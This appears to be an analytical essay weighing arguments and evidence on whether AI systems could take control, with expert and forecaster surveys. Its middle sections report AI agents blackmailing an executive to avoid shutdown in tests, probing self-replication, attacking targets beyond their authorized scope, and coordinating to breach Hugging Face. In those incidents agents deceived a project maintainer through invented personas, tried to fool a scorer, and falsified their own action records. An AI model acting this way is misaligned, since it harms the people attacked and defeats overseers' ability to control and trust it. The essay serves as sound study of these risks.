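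Grace's second objection is that small errors in an AI system's values may not be disastrous. Yudkowsky had argued that human value is fragile. If a designer forgot to include boredom, the machine might make people repeat one perfect moment for ever. Grace compares this to a child who draws a face and forgets the nose. Image generators learn from many photographs and almost never leave out the nose, so a system that learned values from many examples might also come close to human values. People's values differ too, and most of us could live with a future shaped by somebody else's.

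This is a good reply to the old idea of a programmer writing down a list of values. But a system can know what people value without caring about it. Grace accepts that training might accidentally produce a system that only pretends to have the intended goals, in which case its real goals could be almost anything. The accuracy of image generators is no evidence against this possibility.

Even a system with the wrong goals may have no good reason to take over. Someone who mainly wants to win a timed chess game wouldn't start a scheme that takes ten years. Grace would like some good romance and says that ruling the universe might help, but it would take far too much effort to be worth considering. A machine trying to increase Amazon's market share might likewise find that selling things works better than killing people. Whether a takeover would take little enough effort to be worthwhile for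 AI is an empirical question that the theorems about power-seeking don't settle.

Grace also doubts that intelligence brings as much power as the argument assumes. A genius in the Stone Age might struggle all day to fetch a pot of water, while an average person today can order drinks from across the ocean. Most of the modern person's power comes from accumulated knowledge and cooperation. The Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, even with von Neumann's help. An AI system somewhat cleverer than von Neumann would therefore not outdo a whole society. It might also have no money, property or legal rights, and people with good AI tools could compete with it.

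This argument is stronger against a story about one clever machine than against one about millions of them. Chan and colleagues' estimated workforce of 20 million AI researchers would be more like a society than a single von Neumann. Grace herself expects AI systems to be very good at absorbing knowledge and coordinating, and she thinks a lot depends on how much of their work would serve their own goals rather than their owners'.

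She concluded that the risk is a reasonable concern but saw no way to establish that a catastrophe is overwhelmingly likely. (She also thinks the argument proves too much, since it would apply to corporations.)

### Logical possibility and normal technology

The computer scientist Devdatt Dubhashi and the linguist Shalom Lappin were far more dismissive in a 2017 article in Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine. They wrote that much, if not all, of the case for danger rests on "mere logical possibility". Being able to describe a murderous paperclip machine without contradiction does not tell us how probable one is. By contrast, scientists understand the mechanisms of climate change and gene editing well enough to assess the threat. Dubhashi and Lappin judged the probability of superintelligent machines "exceedingly small" for the foreseeable future and considered job losses a much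 more serious danger.

They based this partly on the limits of AI in 2017, when most successes came in narrow tasks with large amounts of labelled data and no system took part in improving itself. Language models have since learned a wide range of skills from mostly unlabelled text, and AI now does some of the work of AI research. These developments weaken this part of their case and any support it gave to Kuipers's earlier verdict of "very small". Their demand for a mechanism is still fair. Carlsmith's six premises describe one, but he estimated the probabilities by judgement rather than measurement.

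Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made a more recent sceptical case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI to electricity, which took decades to change the world because factories and institutions had to reorganize before they could benefit from it. They also distinguish capability from power, arguing that people decide what even a very capable system may control.

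Narayanan and Kapoor therefore reject the paperclip story. They argue that a system would have to work reliably in less important jobs long before anyone trusted it with something important, and one that took its orders absurdly literally would fail there. They also think operators can limit the danger without aligning every system, by restricting a program's permissions, monitoring it and installing automatic cut-offs, much as computer security experts plan for parts of a network to fail. This is a strong objection to the step from a misaligned system to a takeover, but it is weaker against a system that deliberately passes the early tests, or against companies that remove restrictions to get ahead of their rivals.

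In a September 2025 guide to their essay, Narayanan and Kapoor stressed that "normal" does not mean trivial or predictable. That November, they published a joint statement with Daniel Kokotajlo and others who wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress that can end in human extinction. Both sides agreed that alignment is unsolved and that AI should not control critical systems. They also agreed that AI able to match people at nearly everything would not be a normal technology if it arrived soon, but they still disagreed about whether it would arrive soon. Narayanan and Kapoor's case for calm therefore depends partly on a forecast that society will have time to adapt.

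### Yudkowsky and Soares's case for near-certainty

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like present methods, everyone on Earth will die. They don't claim to know when or how this will happen. A beginner playing a top chess program can likewise be sure of losing without being able to predict a single move.

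Yudkowsky and Soares start from the fact that developers grow AI systems rather than designing them part by part. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the system behaves well, but nobody knows what goals the resulting system has. They compare this with evolution, which selected people for having descendants but left them with a taste for sweetness, and people then invented sweeteners without calories. They expect training to produce similarly strange goals, and think few such goals would be best served by keeping people alive. Developers could test a system only while it was too weak to take control, and if their methods failed on a stronger one, they would have no chance to try again.

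In his 2021 exchange with Soares, Carlsmith argued that developers, unlike evolution, can watch for wrong goals and adjust the environment to correct them. Soares doubts that developers understand the inside of AI systems well enough to do this. The comparison with evolution is good evidence that selecting for behaviour can produce unexpected goals, but it can't show how often this happens when someone is trying to prevent it.

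They also disagreed about how suddenly the danger would arrive. Soares argued that someone who gets 90 percent of the way to designing a dangerous microscopic machine doesn't get 90 percent of its effect. Carlsmith pointed to aircraft, which at first flew only hundreds of feet and did not cross an ocean until years later. If AI improves that gradually, people can learn from a series of smaller failures.

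Soares, unlike Narayanan and Kapoor, thinks a sufficiently capable system would not need anyone to give it power. He argues that it could get money anonymously and hire people over the internet to do physical work. This is plausible for small crimes, but a system trying to defeat every government would also have to escape notice or survive a response, perhaps from defenders with their own AI. Yudkowsky and Soares give good reasons to fear a mistake that nobody could correct. Those reasons don't justify near-certainty, because every step in their argument would have to be close to certain, and several rest mainly on analogies.

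### What would count against each step

Carlsmith's third premise combines two claims that *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) separates, namely that systems will have misaligned goals and that they will seek power to achieve them. The claims in the argument also differ in how far evidence can settle them:

| Claim | Kind of claim | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
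| Developers will build capable systems that pursue goals | Empirical | Progress stalls, or customers prefer narrow tools |
| Power is useful for most goals | Mainly conceptual | A proof that most realistic goals are easier to reach without it |
| AI systems will act on this | Empirical | Capable planners accept shutdown even when resistance would help them |
| Their goals will be misaligned | Empirical, once researchers agree on what counts as a goal | Reliable ways of reading a system's goals show that training produced the intended ones |
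| They could overpower people | Empirical, but impossible to test in full | Failures stay small, and defenders with AI keep up with attackers |
| Permanent loss of control would be a catastrophe | Ethical | A good argument that the future would go well under AI rule |

The superforecasters gave the last claim only 40 percent, compared with Carlsmith's 95 percent. He saw this as largely a philosophical disagreement, so he was less inclined to defer to them. He thinks it may eventually be right to share power with AI systems, but only if people choose to.

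Good behaviour is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because a system that wanted power would have a reason to behave well while people were watching. Suppose a safe system passes a test 99 percent of the time and a deceptive one passes 90 percent of the time. By Bayes's rule, a pass multiplies the odds that the system is safe by only 1.1, while a failure multiplies the odds that it is deceptive by ten.

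## What tests and incidents show about AI systems taking control

Several steps in the takeover argument are claims about how AI systems behave, and since 2025 researchers have been able to observe some of this behaviour. Some of the evidence comes from staged tests, in which researchers create a situation that invites an AI system to break rules and count how often it does. The rest comes from incidents in which AI agents reached real computers or people without permission. The tests are artificial, but researchers can repeat them under different conditions. Investigators of an incident have only one real event to study and must reconstruct its causes from incomplete records.

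### Blackmail, self-replication and attacks outside the target

In June 2025, Anthropic published an experiment on sixteen models from several developers. Each model handled email at a fictional company and learned from the messages that an executive was having an affair and was about to shut the model down. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash threatened to reveal the affair in 96 percent of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did so in 80 percent. The researchers had deliberately left the models few other ways to avoid the shutdown.

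A system that could copy itself to other computers would have less need for blackmail. RepliBench, a set of tests published in 2025 by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), measures the abilities this would take: obtaining resources, stealing a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), installing the model on new computers and keeping it running there. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of the five models tested, had a better than even chance of succeeding within ten attempts in 15 of the 20 groups of tasks. The models could rent cloud computers and write programs that spread themselves, but they struggled with identity checks, and AISI concluded that they were not yet a credible threat. A model that passes every test might still fail to combine the abilities, so the tests are better at ruling out self-replication than at proving that a model can do it. AISI later found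 that several of the abilities were improving, "but only in controlled, simplified environments".

More recent tests measure whether agents stay within the limits of a hacking exercise. In OpenAI's test, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorized target 48 percent of the time and its successor, GPT-6 Astra, never did, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. But in a fully simulated test by AISI, a pre-release version of Astra completed an unrequested attack on software suppliers outside its target in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for Sol, The Next Web reported in September 2026. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because AISI counted completed attacks, and a more capable model could complete more of them without being more willing to try.

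The blackmail scenario resembles the plot of a thriller, and a model trained on a great deal of fiction may have been continuing the story. The 96 percent figure therefore doesn't show how often an AI office assistant would blackmail anyone. The experiment was meant to find out whether there were any circumstances in which models would do so.

Models may also recognize that they are in a test. When Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4 to consider first whether it was in one, it blackmailed the executive in 55 percent of the runs in which it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5 percent of the runs in which it concluded that it was being tested. This counts against the idea that models misbehave only when they think nothing is at stake, although a model's stated conclusion may not have determined its choice. Good results are also harder to trust if models behave better when they suspect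 a test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability, partly because of evidence that the model notices evaluations.

### AISI's 122 runs

AISI's *Incident Report* describes a July 2026 test in which AI agents took unauthorized actions against real people and organizations. AISI set up a hacking challenge for seven models on simulated networks and ran it 122 times. It gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and it switched off the developers' filters against hacking. The agents took 19 unauthorized actions across ten of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in 1 of its 35 runs.

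In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It invented several people and used them to press the project's maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer refused to accept the code. AISI noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, about three days after the behaviour began, and stopped every run within an hour. It found no resulting harm.

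Nine runs in 43 is a poor estimate of how often Mythos 5 would do this from a fresh start. Most of the actions were part of one sustained effort by a single agent, which left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used. AISI had also set up some runs wrongly, so the agents believed they could not solve the challenge within the rules. But agents sometimes went beyond the rules even when they had the instructions they needed.

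AISI had given the agents internet access, so none of them broke out of its test environment. It had not told them what they were forbidden to do online. AISI also can't say how far the agents believed they were in a fictional scenario. If they did, the objection about test recognition points to a danger, because an agent that mistakes real people for characters in a test can still harm them.

Anthropic made a similar disclosure on 30 July. According to Anadolu Agency, three Anthropic models, including Mythos 5, had broken into three organizations during misconfigured evaluations, some as early as April.

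### The intrusion into Hugging Face

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced on 16 July 2026 that it had suffered a security breach. Four days later, OpenAI found evidence that its agents were responsible. The agents had been taking ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a hidden piece of data. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. It had tried to isolate the agents from the internet and from each other, but they all fetched software from the same internal store.

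According to OpenAI's technical report, the trouble began in May, when an agent that needed a missing file left a note in the store asking others to upload it. Other agents found the note and added their own. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run whose agents were exchanging messages this way, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. The agents' traffic crashed the store on 4 July. OpenAI replaced it, blocked the weaknesses it had found and resumed testing on 7 July.

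By the next day, agents had found a new way to leave messages. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with a researcher from the non-profit Redwood Research, covers the following days. About 1,200 agents used the main message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face. Roughly 95 percent of the attackers were copies of an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

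Many of the agents had an impossible task, because an estimated 30 to 40 percent of ExploitGym's programs cannot be broken into through the specified flaw. Within hours, the agents worked out how to calculate the flags without breaking into anything. But they had read the paper that describes ExploitGym and inferred that an automated scorer would check the record of their actions and disqualify any agent that had got its flag improperly. Hundreds of agents therefore spent days trying to defeat this check. OpenAI had not set one up, and an agent could have passed by submitting its calculated flag.

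One agent with a large remaining budget sent hundreds of assignments to others, which often passed parts of the work on. Agents set up mailboxes, put certain agents in charge of shared tools and agreed on ways to veto a plan. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began signing their messages cryptographically. Some agents recruited others whose budgets had nearly run out, persuading them to risk failing their own tasks in experiments that would help the rest.

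The agents' coordination was often clumsy. One agent allowed about forty seconds for objections to a risky plan, heard none and went ahead. The agents never found a general way to fool the scorer during the days METR studied. METR could not tell how much of their cooperation helped and how much distracted them.

On 10 July, an agent found working Hugging Face login credentials exposed on the internet. The next day, agents used weaknesses in the company's servers to read internal files and then to run their own programs. They gained administrator-level access to one group of servers and downloaded four private collections of code. METR had an AI system sort the motives in the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time:

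| Motive (an agent could have several) | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked rather than steal the answers, though it did not have time to check the sorting closely.

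Agents often acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One refused to take part, and another decided not to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines. But of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90 percent joined in. About 7 percent of the agents METR studied also falsified part of the record of their own actions. METR found only small trials of this, and the agents' stated aim was always to fool the scorer, not people.

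Many agents, including the attack's leading coordinators, stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, and METR doesn't know why. Hugging Face shut out the others on 13 July. OpenAI began investigating only after an alert on 19 July, when agents were taking control of parts of its own research systems.

METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI. OpenAI set the dates they could study and could remove confidential information from their report, though METR says it marked any removal that mattered to its conclusions. A more serious limitation is that the records were far too long for people to read, so the investigators relied on summaries by GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. They found that the summaries tended to be written from the attackers' point of view, and they could not rule out that the model was deliberately deceiving them.

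### What a takeover would need

| Requirement | What happened in these cases | How much they show |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting goals | Agents worked for days and handed unfinished work to others, but only to pass an assigned test | Part |
| Resources | Agents obtained credentials, accounts and computing power that belonged to other people | Part |
| Survival after discovery | The misuse returned after OpenAI's first repairs, but OpenAI could still shut the models down | Part |
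| Coordination | Hundreds of agents divided up the work of one attack | Shown |
| Advantage over institutions | AISI and the companies stopped the activity once they understood it | Nothing |

These cases support Omohundro's claim that resources help with almost any goal. Two-thirds of the agents in METR's sample were interested in infrastructure or credentials, although OpenAI had asked each only to break into one program. The cases are not evidence that AI systems want to rule people, because the agents' motives concerned the test, its scorer and one another.

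The evidence on self-preservation is less clear. Omohundro expected agents to resist being turned off, but some ExploitGym agents accepted the end of their own run to get information for the others. Several believed they had already ruined their chance of passing, so by Omohundro's reasoning they had little left to protect. If agents generally put a shared aim ahead of their own survival, switching one off would do little to stop the rest.

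OpenAI had trained the research model while agents were using the earlier message board, so replacing the store could not remove anything the model had learned from it. On 19 July, agents based on another model found keys that earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain administrator access. But the models still ran on OpenAI's computers, so an agent would need to establish a working copy somewhere else to survive a shutdown. RepliBench's tasks are meant to measure this ability.

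### Early signs or engineering failures

Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, gave her personal view on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that the attack was "a major warning shot" and might be the last. The case for calling it a warning shot is that nobody told the agents to organize or to attack a company, and that their own reasoning often identified the attack as out of bounds. AISI was also worried that some of the attempts in its test had only narrowly failed, stopped by an alert person rather than a technical barrier.

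Others stress the mistakes of the people in charge. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) points to gaps in monitoring and governance. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, thought the agent "wasn't trying to break things", according to Fortune (2026). On this reading, OpenAI made mistakes that engineers can correct: it gave persistent agents impossible tasks, let them share a store that didn't keep its users apart, and ignored an alarm.

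Hugging Face announced the breach before OpenAI had linked it to its own agents. That order of events is hard to explain if the breach was a publicity stunt by the developers, as some commentators suspected, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons.

The engineering failures explain how the agents got out, but not why nearly all the agents on the board joined the attack once they could. OpenAI concluded that alignment had failed as much as security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*. Better barriers would probably have prevented the intrusion without changing what the agents were inclined to do. The incident supports Narayanan and Kapoor's advice to restrict and monitor AI systems, but it weakens the case for their confidence that operators will do so, since even a leading developer and a government safety institute left gaps.

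These cases are much stronger evidence that AI systems will break rules to complete their tasks than that they could overpower people. Carlsmith's fourth premise requires more than a trillion dollars of damage, and none of these cases came close. He also expected smaller failures to lead to corrections. After the intrusion, OpenAI locked away the research model and blocked ExploitGym, and developers later paused some of their work. But OpenAI's repairs after the alert of 27 June did not prevent the attack of 11 July, two weeks later.

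## What experts and forecasters estimate

Tests and incidents cannot yield a probability of takeover, because nobody knows how many smaller failures to expect before a takeover. Carlsmith calculated his estimate from six judgements of his own. Other researchers have asked thousands of AI scientists, as well as people with good forecasting records, about AI risk. The typical answers range from less than half a percent to 10 percent, partly because these people disagree and partly because they were asked about different events.

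### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, ran this tournament from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were superforecasters and experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers. The organizers rewarded them for accurate forecasts and for arguments that persuaded others. They defined extinction as fewer than 5,000 people remaining alive, and a catastrophe as more than 10 percent of humanity dying within five years.

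The median superforecaster gave AI a 0.38 percent chance of causing extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave it 3 percent. For a catastrophe caused by AI, their estimates were 2.13 and 12 percent. The two groups also disagreed about other dangers. According to *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the superforecasters put the risk of extinction from any cause at 1 percent and the experts at 6 percent.

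Superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were almost twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe, but that AI was roughly ten times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* suggests this may be because AI could deliberately hunt down survivors. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog, had put the risk of extinction from AI at 33 percent and wondered why the tournament's participants were so much less worried. He suspected that many of them had never encountered the arguments before and could not absorb them in a couple of months while debating a dozen other questions.

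No prize can reward a correct forecast of human extinction, because nobody would be alive to receive it. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) point out in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that forecasting tournaments are also poorly suited to the subject because forecasters learn too slowly whether they were right, and because it is hard to find short-term events that can stand in for the long-term outcome.

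### Surveys of AI researchers

Many of Kuipers's colleagues were more worried than he was. In *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2025) describe a questionnaire they sent to four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013. The respondents gave about a one in three chance that human-level machines, and the superintelligence they expected to follow, would be "bad" or "extremely bad" for humanity. But "bad" covers much more than a takeover, and some respondents had attended conferences on general AI, whose attendees probably took the idea more seriously than most researchers did.

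AI Impacts, the group that Grace leads, has since run four much larger surveys, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. It kept the questions nearly identical so that the results would be comparable, according to its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). In the best-known question, researchers estimate how likely it is that advances in AI will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", with no date specified. In 2023, 1,321 researchers answered it, and their median estimate was 5 percent and their mean 16.2 percent.

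AI Impacts ran the latest survey in December 2024 but published it only in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business news site, reports that the median had risen to 10 percent and the mean to 18.3 percent. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published in six leading venues in 2023. About 10 percent replied, and 1,580 respondents remained after it removed people it had invited by mistake. The sample probably contains too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which now publish less in those venues.

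The same researchers thought there was an even chance that machines would outperform people at every task, and more cheaply, by 2042. That year was 2061 in the 2016 survey and 2047 in the 2023 survey. But when AI Impacts asked when all occupations could be automated, the answer was 2098. A machine that does every task better and more cheaply than people could presumably do every job, so the 56-year gap is hard to defend, and AI Impacts could not fully explain it. The answers depend heavily on how the question is worded, which matters when they are used as forecasts.

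Researchers can worry about AI's risks without wanting to slow its development. When asked in 2024 which pace of development would make them most hopeful about the next five years, 34 percent of researchers chose a faster one and 34 percent a slower one. Opinion may have shifted since then. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a new survey in which more than half the researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI.

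AI Impacts has also asked how likely it is that AI-driven research would cause an intelligence explosion, making technological progress more than ten times faster within a few years. Answers ranged from "quite unlikely" to "quite likely", and about half of respondents gave it at least an even chance. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) explored the reasons for such views in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. In August and September 2025, they interviewed 25 researchers from universities and companies such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind, out of 182 they had invited. They defined an explosion as a process that eventually continues without people. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks, and only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively. But 16 also expressed doubts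 about explosive growth because of technical limits, most often a shortage of computing power.

People at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. One interviewee said that an academic who raised the subject risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Other interviewees pointed out that believers tend to join the companies, and that the companies have an incentive to impress investors. Field and colleagues chose some participants through personal contacts and did not ask for probabilities, so the study is better evidence of why researchers hold their views than of how common those views are.

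### The 2026 panel

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly puts new questions to AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, it asked them about the probability of an AI-caused catastrophe, again defined as the death of more than 10 percent of humanity within five years. Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek version of a Bloomberg column, gives the results. The median expert put the probability at 0.3 percent by 2030, 2 percent by 2050 and 5 percent by 2100. The median superforecaster put it at 0.1, 0.88 and 2.4 percent for the same years.

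In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute then asked the panel to assume a particular speed of progress. The experts' median for 2100 was 2 percent in the slow scenario, where AI in 2030 is merely a capable assistant, and 10 percent in the rapid one, where it matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical tasks. Optimists and pessimists agreed that fast progress is more dangerous because it leaves society less time to adapt.

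The panel considered a smaller disaster much more likely. The median expert gave a 62 percent chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion of damage. The median superforecaster put the chance at 70 percent, and the public put it at 35 percent.

All these answers came before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, so they can't show whether the attack changed anyone's mind.

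| Who answered, and when | What was asked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Experts surveyed by Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | "Bad" or "extremely bad" outcome of machines with human-level ability or more | About 1 in 3 |
| Tournament, 2022 | AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive by 2100 | Superforecasters 0.38%, AI experts 3% |
| Tournament, 2022 | AI kills more than 10% of people within five years, by 2100 | Superforecasters 2.13%, AI experts 12% |
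| AI Impacts, 2023 | Extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment, at any date | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | The same | Median 10%, mean 18.3% |
| AI Impacts, 2016, 2022 and 2023 | AI-driven research makes technological progress more than ten times faster within a few years | About half gave at least an even chance |
| 25 interviewees, August–September 2025 | Views on automated AI research and an intelligence explosion | 20 ranked automated research among the worst AI risks; no probabilities |
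| LEAP, May–June 2026 | AI kills more than 10% of people within five years, by 2100 | Superforecasters 2.4%, experts 5% |

### Why the figures differ

None of the figures in the table is simply the probability of a takeover. The AI Impacts question includes outcomes in which people survive but permanently lose control to AI, while the tournament and LEAP counted only deaths. Someone who was sure that AI would take permanent control and keep everyone alive could answer 100 percent to AI Impacts and zero to the others. LEAP's participants also considered engineered diseases, autonomous weapons and nuclear escalation, where people might still be giving the orders.

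Experts give much higher estimates when the threshold for disaster is lower. In a study led by MIT FutureTech, 272 experts counted a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or civilization-scale damage to democracy or privacy as a catastrophe. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that they judged 18 of 24 AI risks more than 10 percent likely to cause one by 2030. For the same year, LEAP's experts gave a 0.3 percent chance of an event that would kill more than 800 million people.

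Small changes in wording also affect the estimates. In 2023, AI Impacts asked some of its respondents specifically about extinction or disempowerment caused by people's inability to control AI. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) gives a median of 10 percent for this question, against 5 percent for AI in general, even though a single cause cannot be more likely than all the causes together. The two groups only partly overlapped, so individuals did not necessarily contradict themselves, but the mention of lost control seems to have made the danger easier to imagine. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* makes the broader complaint that asking about extinction at all promotes the idea.

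A team at University College London avoided this by asking an open question. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed more than 4,000 researchers and asked "What worries you most about AI?", according to Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* Only 3 percent named existential risk. This doesn't contradict the AI Impacts result, because a person can believe there is a 5 percent chance of disaster and still worry more about fake videos, which are already here. In the AI Impacts survey, too, 83 percent were seriously concerned about false information, and 46 percent about powerful AI with the wrong goals.

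Who is surveyed can affect the result more than anything else. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey of people who attended a talk at Harvard. They answered almost the same question that AI Impacts had used, and their median answer before the talk was between 40 and 60 percent. People who attend a talk about extinction are more likely to fear it. AI Impacts used a much better method, writing to everyone in the venues it chose, but nine in ten did not reply. In 2023 it found that most groups of researchers had responded at similar rates. This rules out some distortions, but worried people in every group may still have been more likely to answer.

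The mean and the median can also differ widely. If six people in ten answer 2 percent and the other four answer 40 percent, the median is 2 percent and the mean is about 17 percent. The AI Impacts answers are skewed in this way, since a quarter of the researchers in 2024 answered 25 percent or more. A newspaper that reports 18 percent (the mean) and one that reports 10 percent (the median) may both be right, but the median is closer to what a typical respondent believes.

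People also prefer familiar numbers. Someone who finds extinction very unlikely may write 1 percent without considering whether one in a thousand or one in a million would be more accurate. If a hundred people believed the chance was 0.1 percent and all wrote 1 percent, the survey result would be ten times too high. Because answers cluster at round numbers, a small change in opinion can also move the median a lot. In 2024, 51 percent of the AI Impacts respondents gave a probability of at least 10 percent. If two in every hundred had written 5 percent instead of 10, the median would have dropped below 10, probably much closer to the 2023 figure. Opinion may therefore have changed only a little between the two surveys, even though the median doubled.

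Well-known researchers often give their own estimates. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic puts the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade at more than 10 percent, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind says at least 10 percent, which he calls "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Geoffrey Irving, who worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, compares humanity's chances to a coin toss, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. Paul Christiano, a prominent safety researcher, gives no number but sees a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control very soon, according to Chivers's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction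 warning* (2026). These people know the technology well, but they have not published how they reached their figures, and journalists quote them partly because the figures are alarming.

### Eight weeks of argument

The Forecasting Research Institute tested Alexander's suspicion that the tournament's sceptics had not understood the case for worry. In April and May 2023 it ran an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. It recruited eleven people who were concerned about AI and eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31 hours. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues reported the results in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024).

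A sceptical group and a concerned group estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant either extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or a world economy of less than $1 trillion a year. A takeover that left billions of people alive and the factories running would not count. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent, and the concerned group's fell from 25 to 20 percent. The sceptics contributed little to that fall. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to take notice after the release of GPT-4.

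Both groups could summarize the other side's arguments well, so Alexander's explanation is probably wrong, at least for these sceptics. Both also expected AI to become powerful. The median sceptic gave a 90 percent chance that by 2100 AI would exceed human performance in more than 95 percent of economically relevant fields, and the median concerned participant gave 88 percent. The groups disagreed about how soon AI would be far beyond people in every respect, how often it would develop deadly goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

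Much of the dispute was about timing. The concerned group's median estimate for when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, compared with 2450 for the sceptics. The sceptics put the chance of some very bad outcome from AI within the next thousand years at 30 percent, not far below the concerned group's 40 percent. Those outcomes included extinction, the loss of half the population through misaligned AI, and widespread misery.

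The participants also looked for questions whose answers, known before 2030, would bring the two sides closer. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. The sceptics said that demonstrations of such abilities would shift their views, whereas theoretical arguments mostly didn't. OpenAI's agents acquired resources in July 2026, but they did not set up a copy of themselves that OpenAI could not switch off, so a sceptic could still reasonably wait for more evidence.

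These differences came from two starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group reasoned that more intelligent species have often wiped out less intelligent ones, as people did with many large mammals. The concerned group also put more trust in arguments with many steps. In the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, one reader suggested that this group had no choice, since anyone who predicts a break with history has to explain how it would happen. Another replied that long arguments about the future are still usually wrong, and that failing to persuade people chosen for their good judgement is a bad sign. The reply has some merit, but those people had earned their reputations on questions about the next few years, where assuming that little will change is usually a good strategy.

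### How the short-term forecasts turned out

By the middle of 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had an answer. Four of them concerned how well AI would do on tests, and both groups had expected less than happened. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities they had assigned to the results:

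| Test | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Knowledge of many subjects (MMLU) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Understanding long texts (QuALITY) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts did better on every test, giving the actual result two to four times the probability that the superforecasters gave it. If the tests had been independent, multiplying these ratios, as Bayes's rule allows, would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. But all four results had a common cause, the unexpectedly fast improvement of language models, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to four. The participants didn't underestimate progress in every technology, since they expected hydrogen from renewable electricity to be much cheaper by 2024 than it was.

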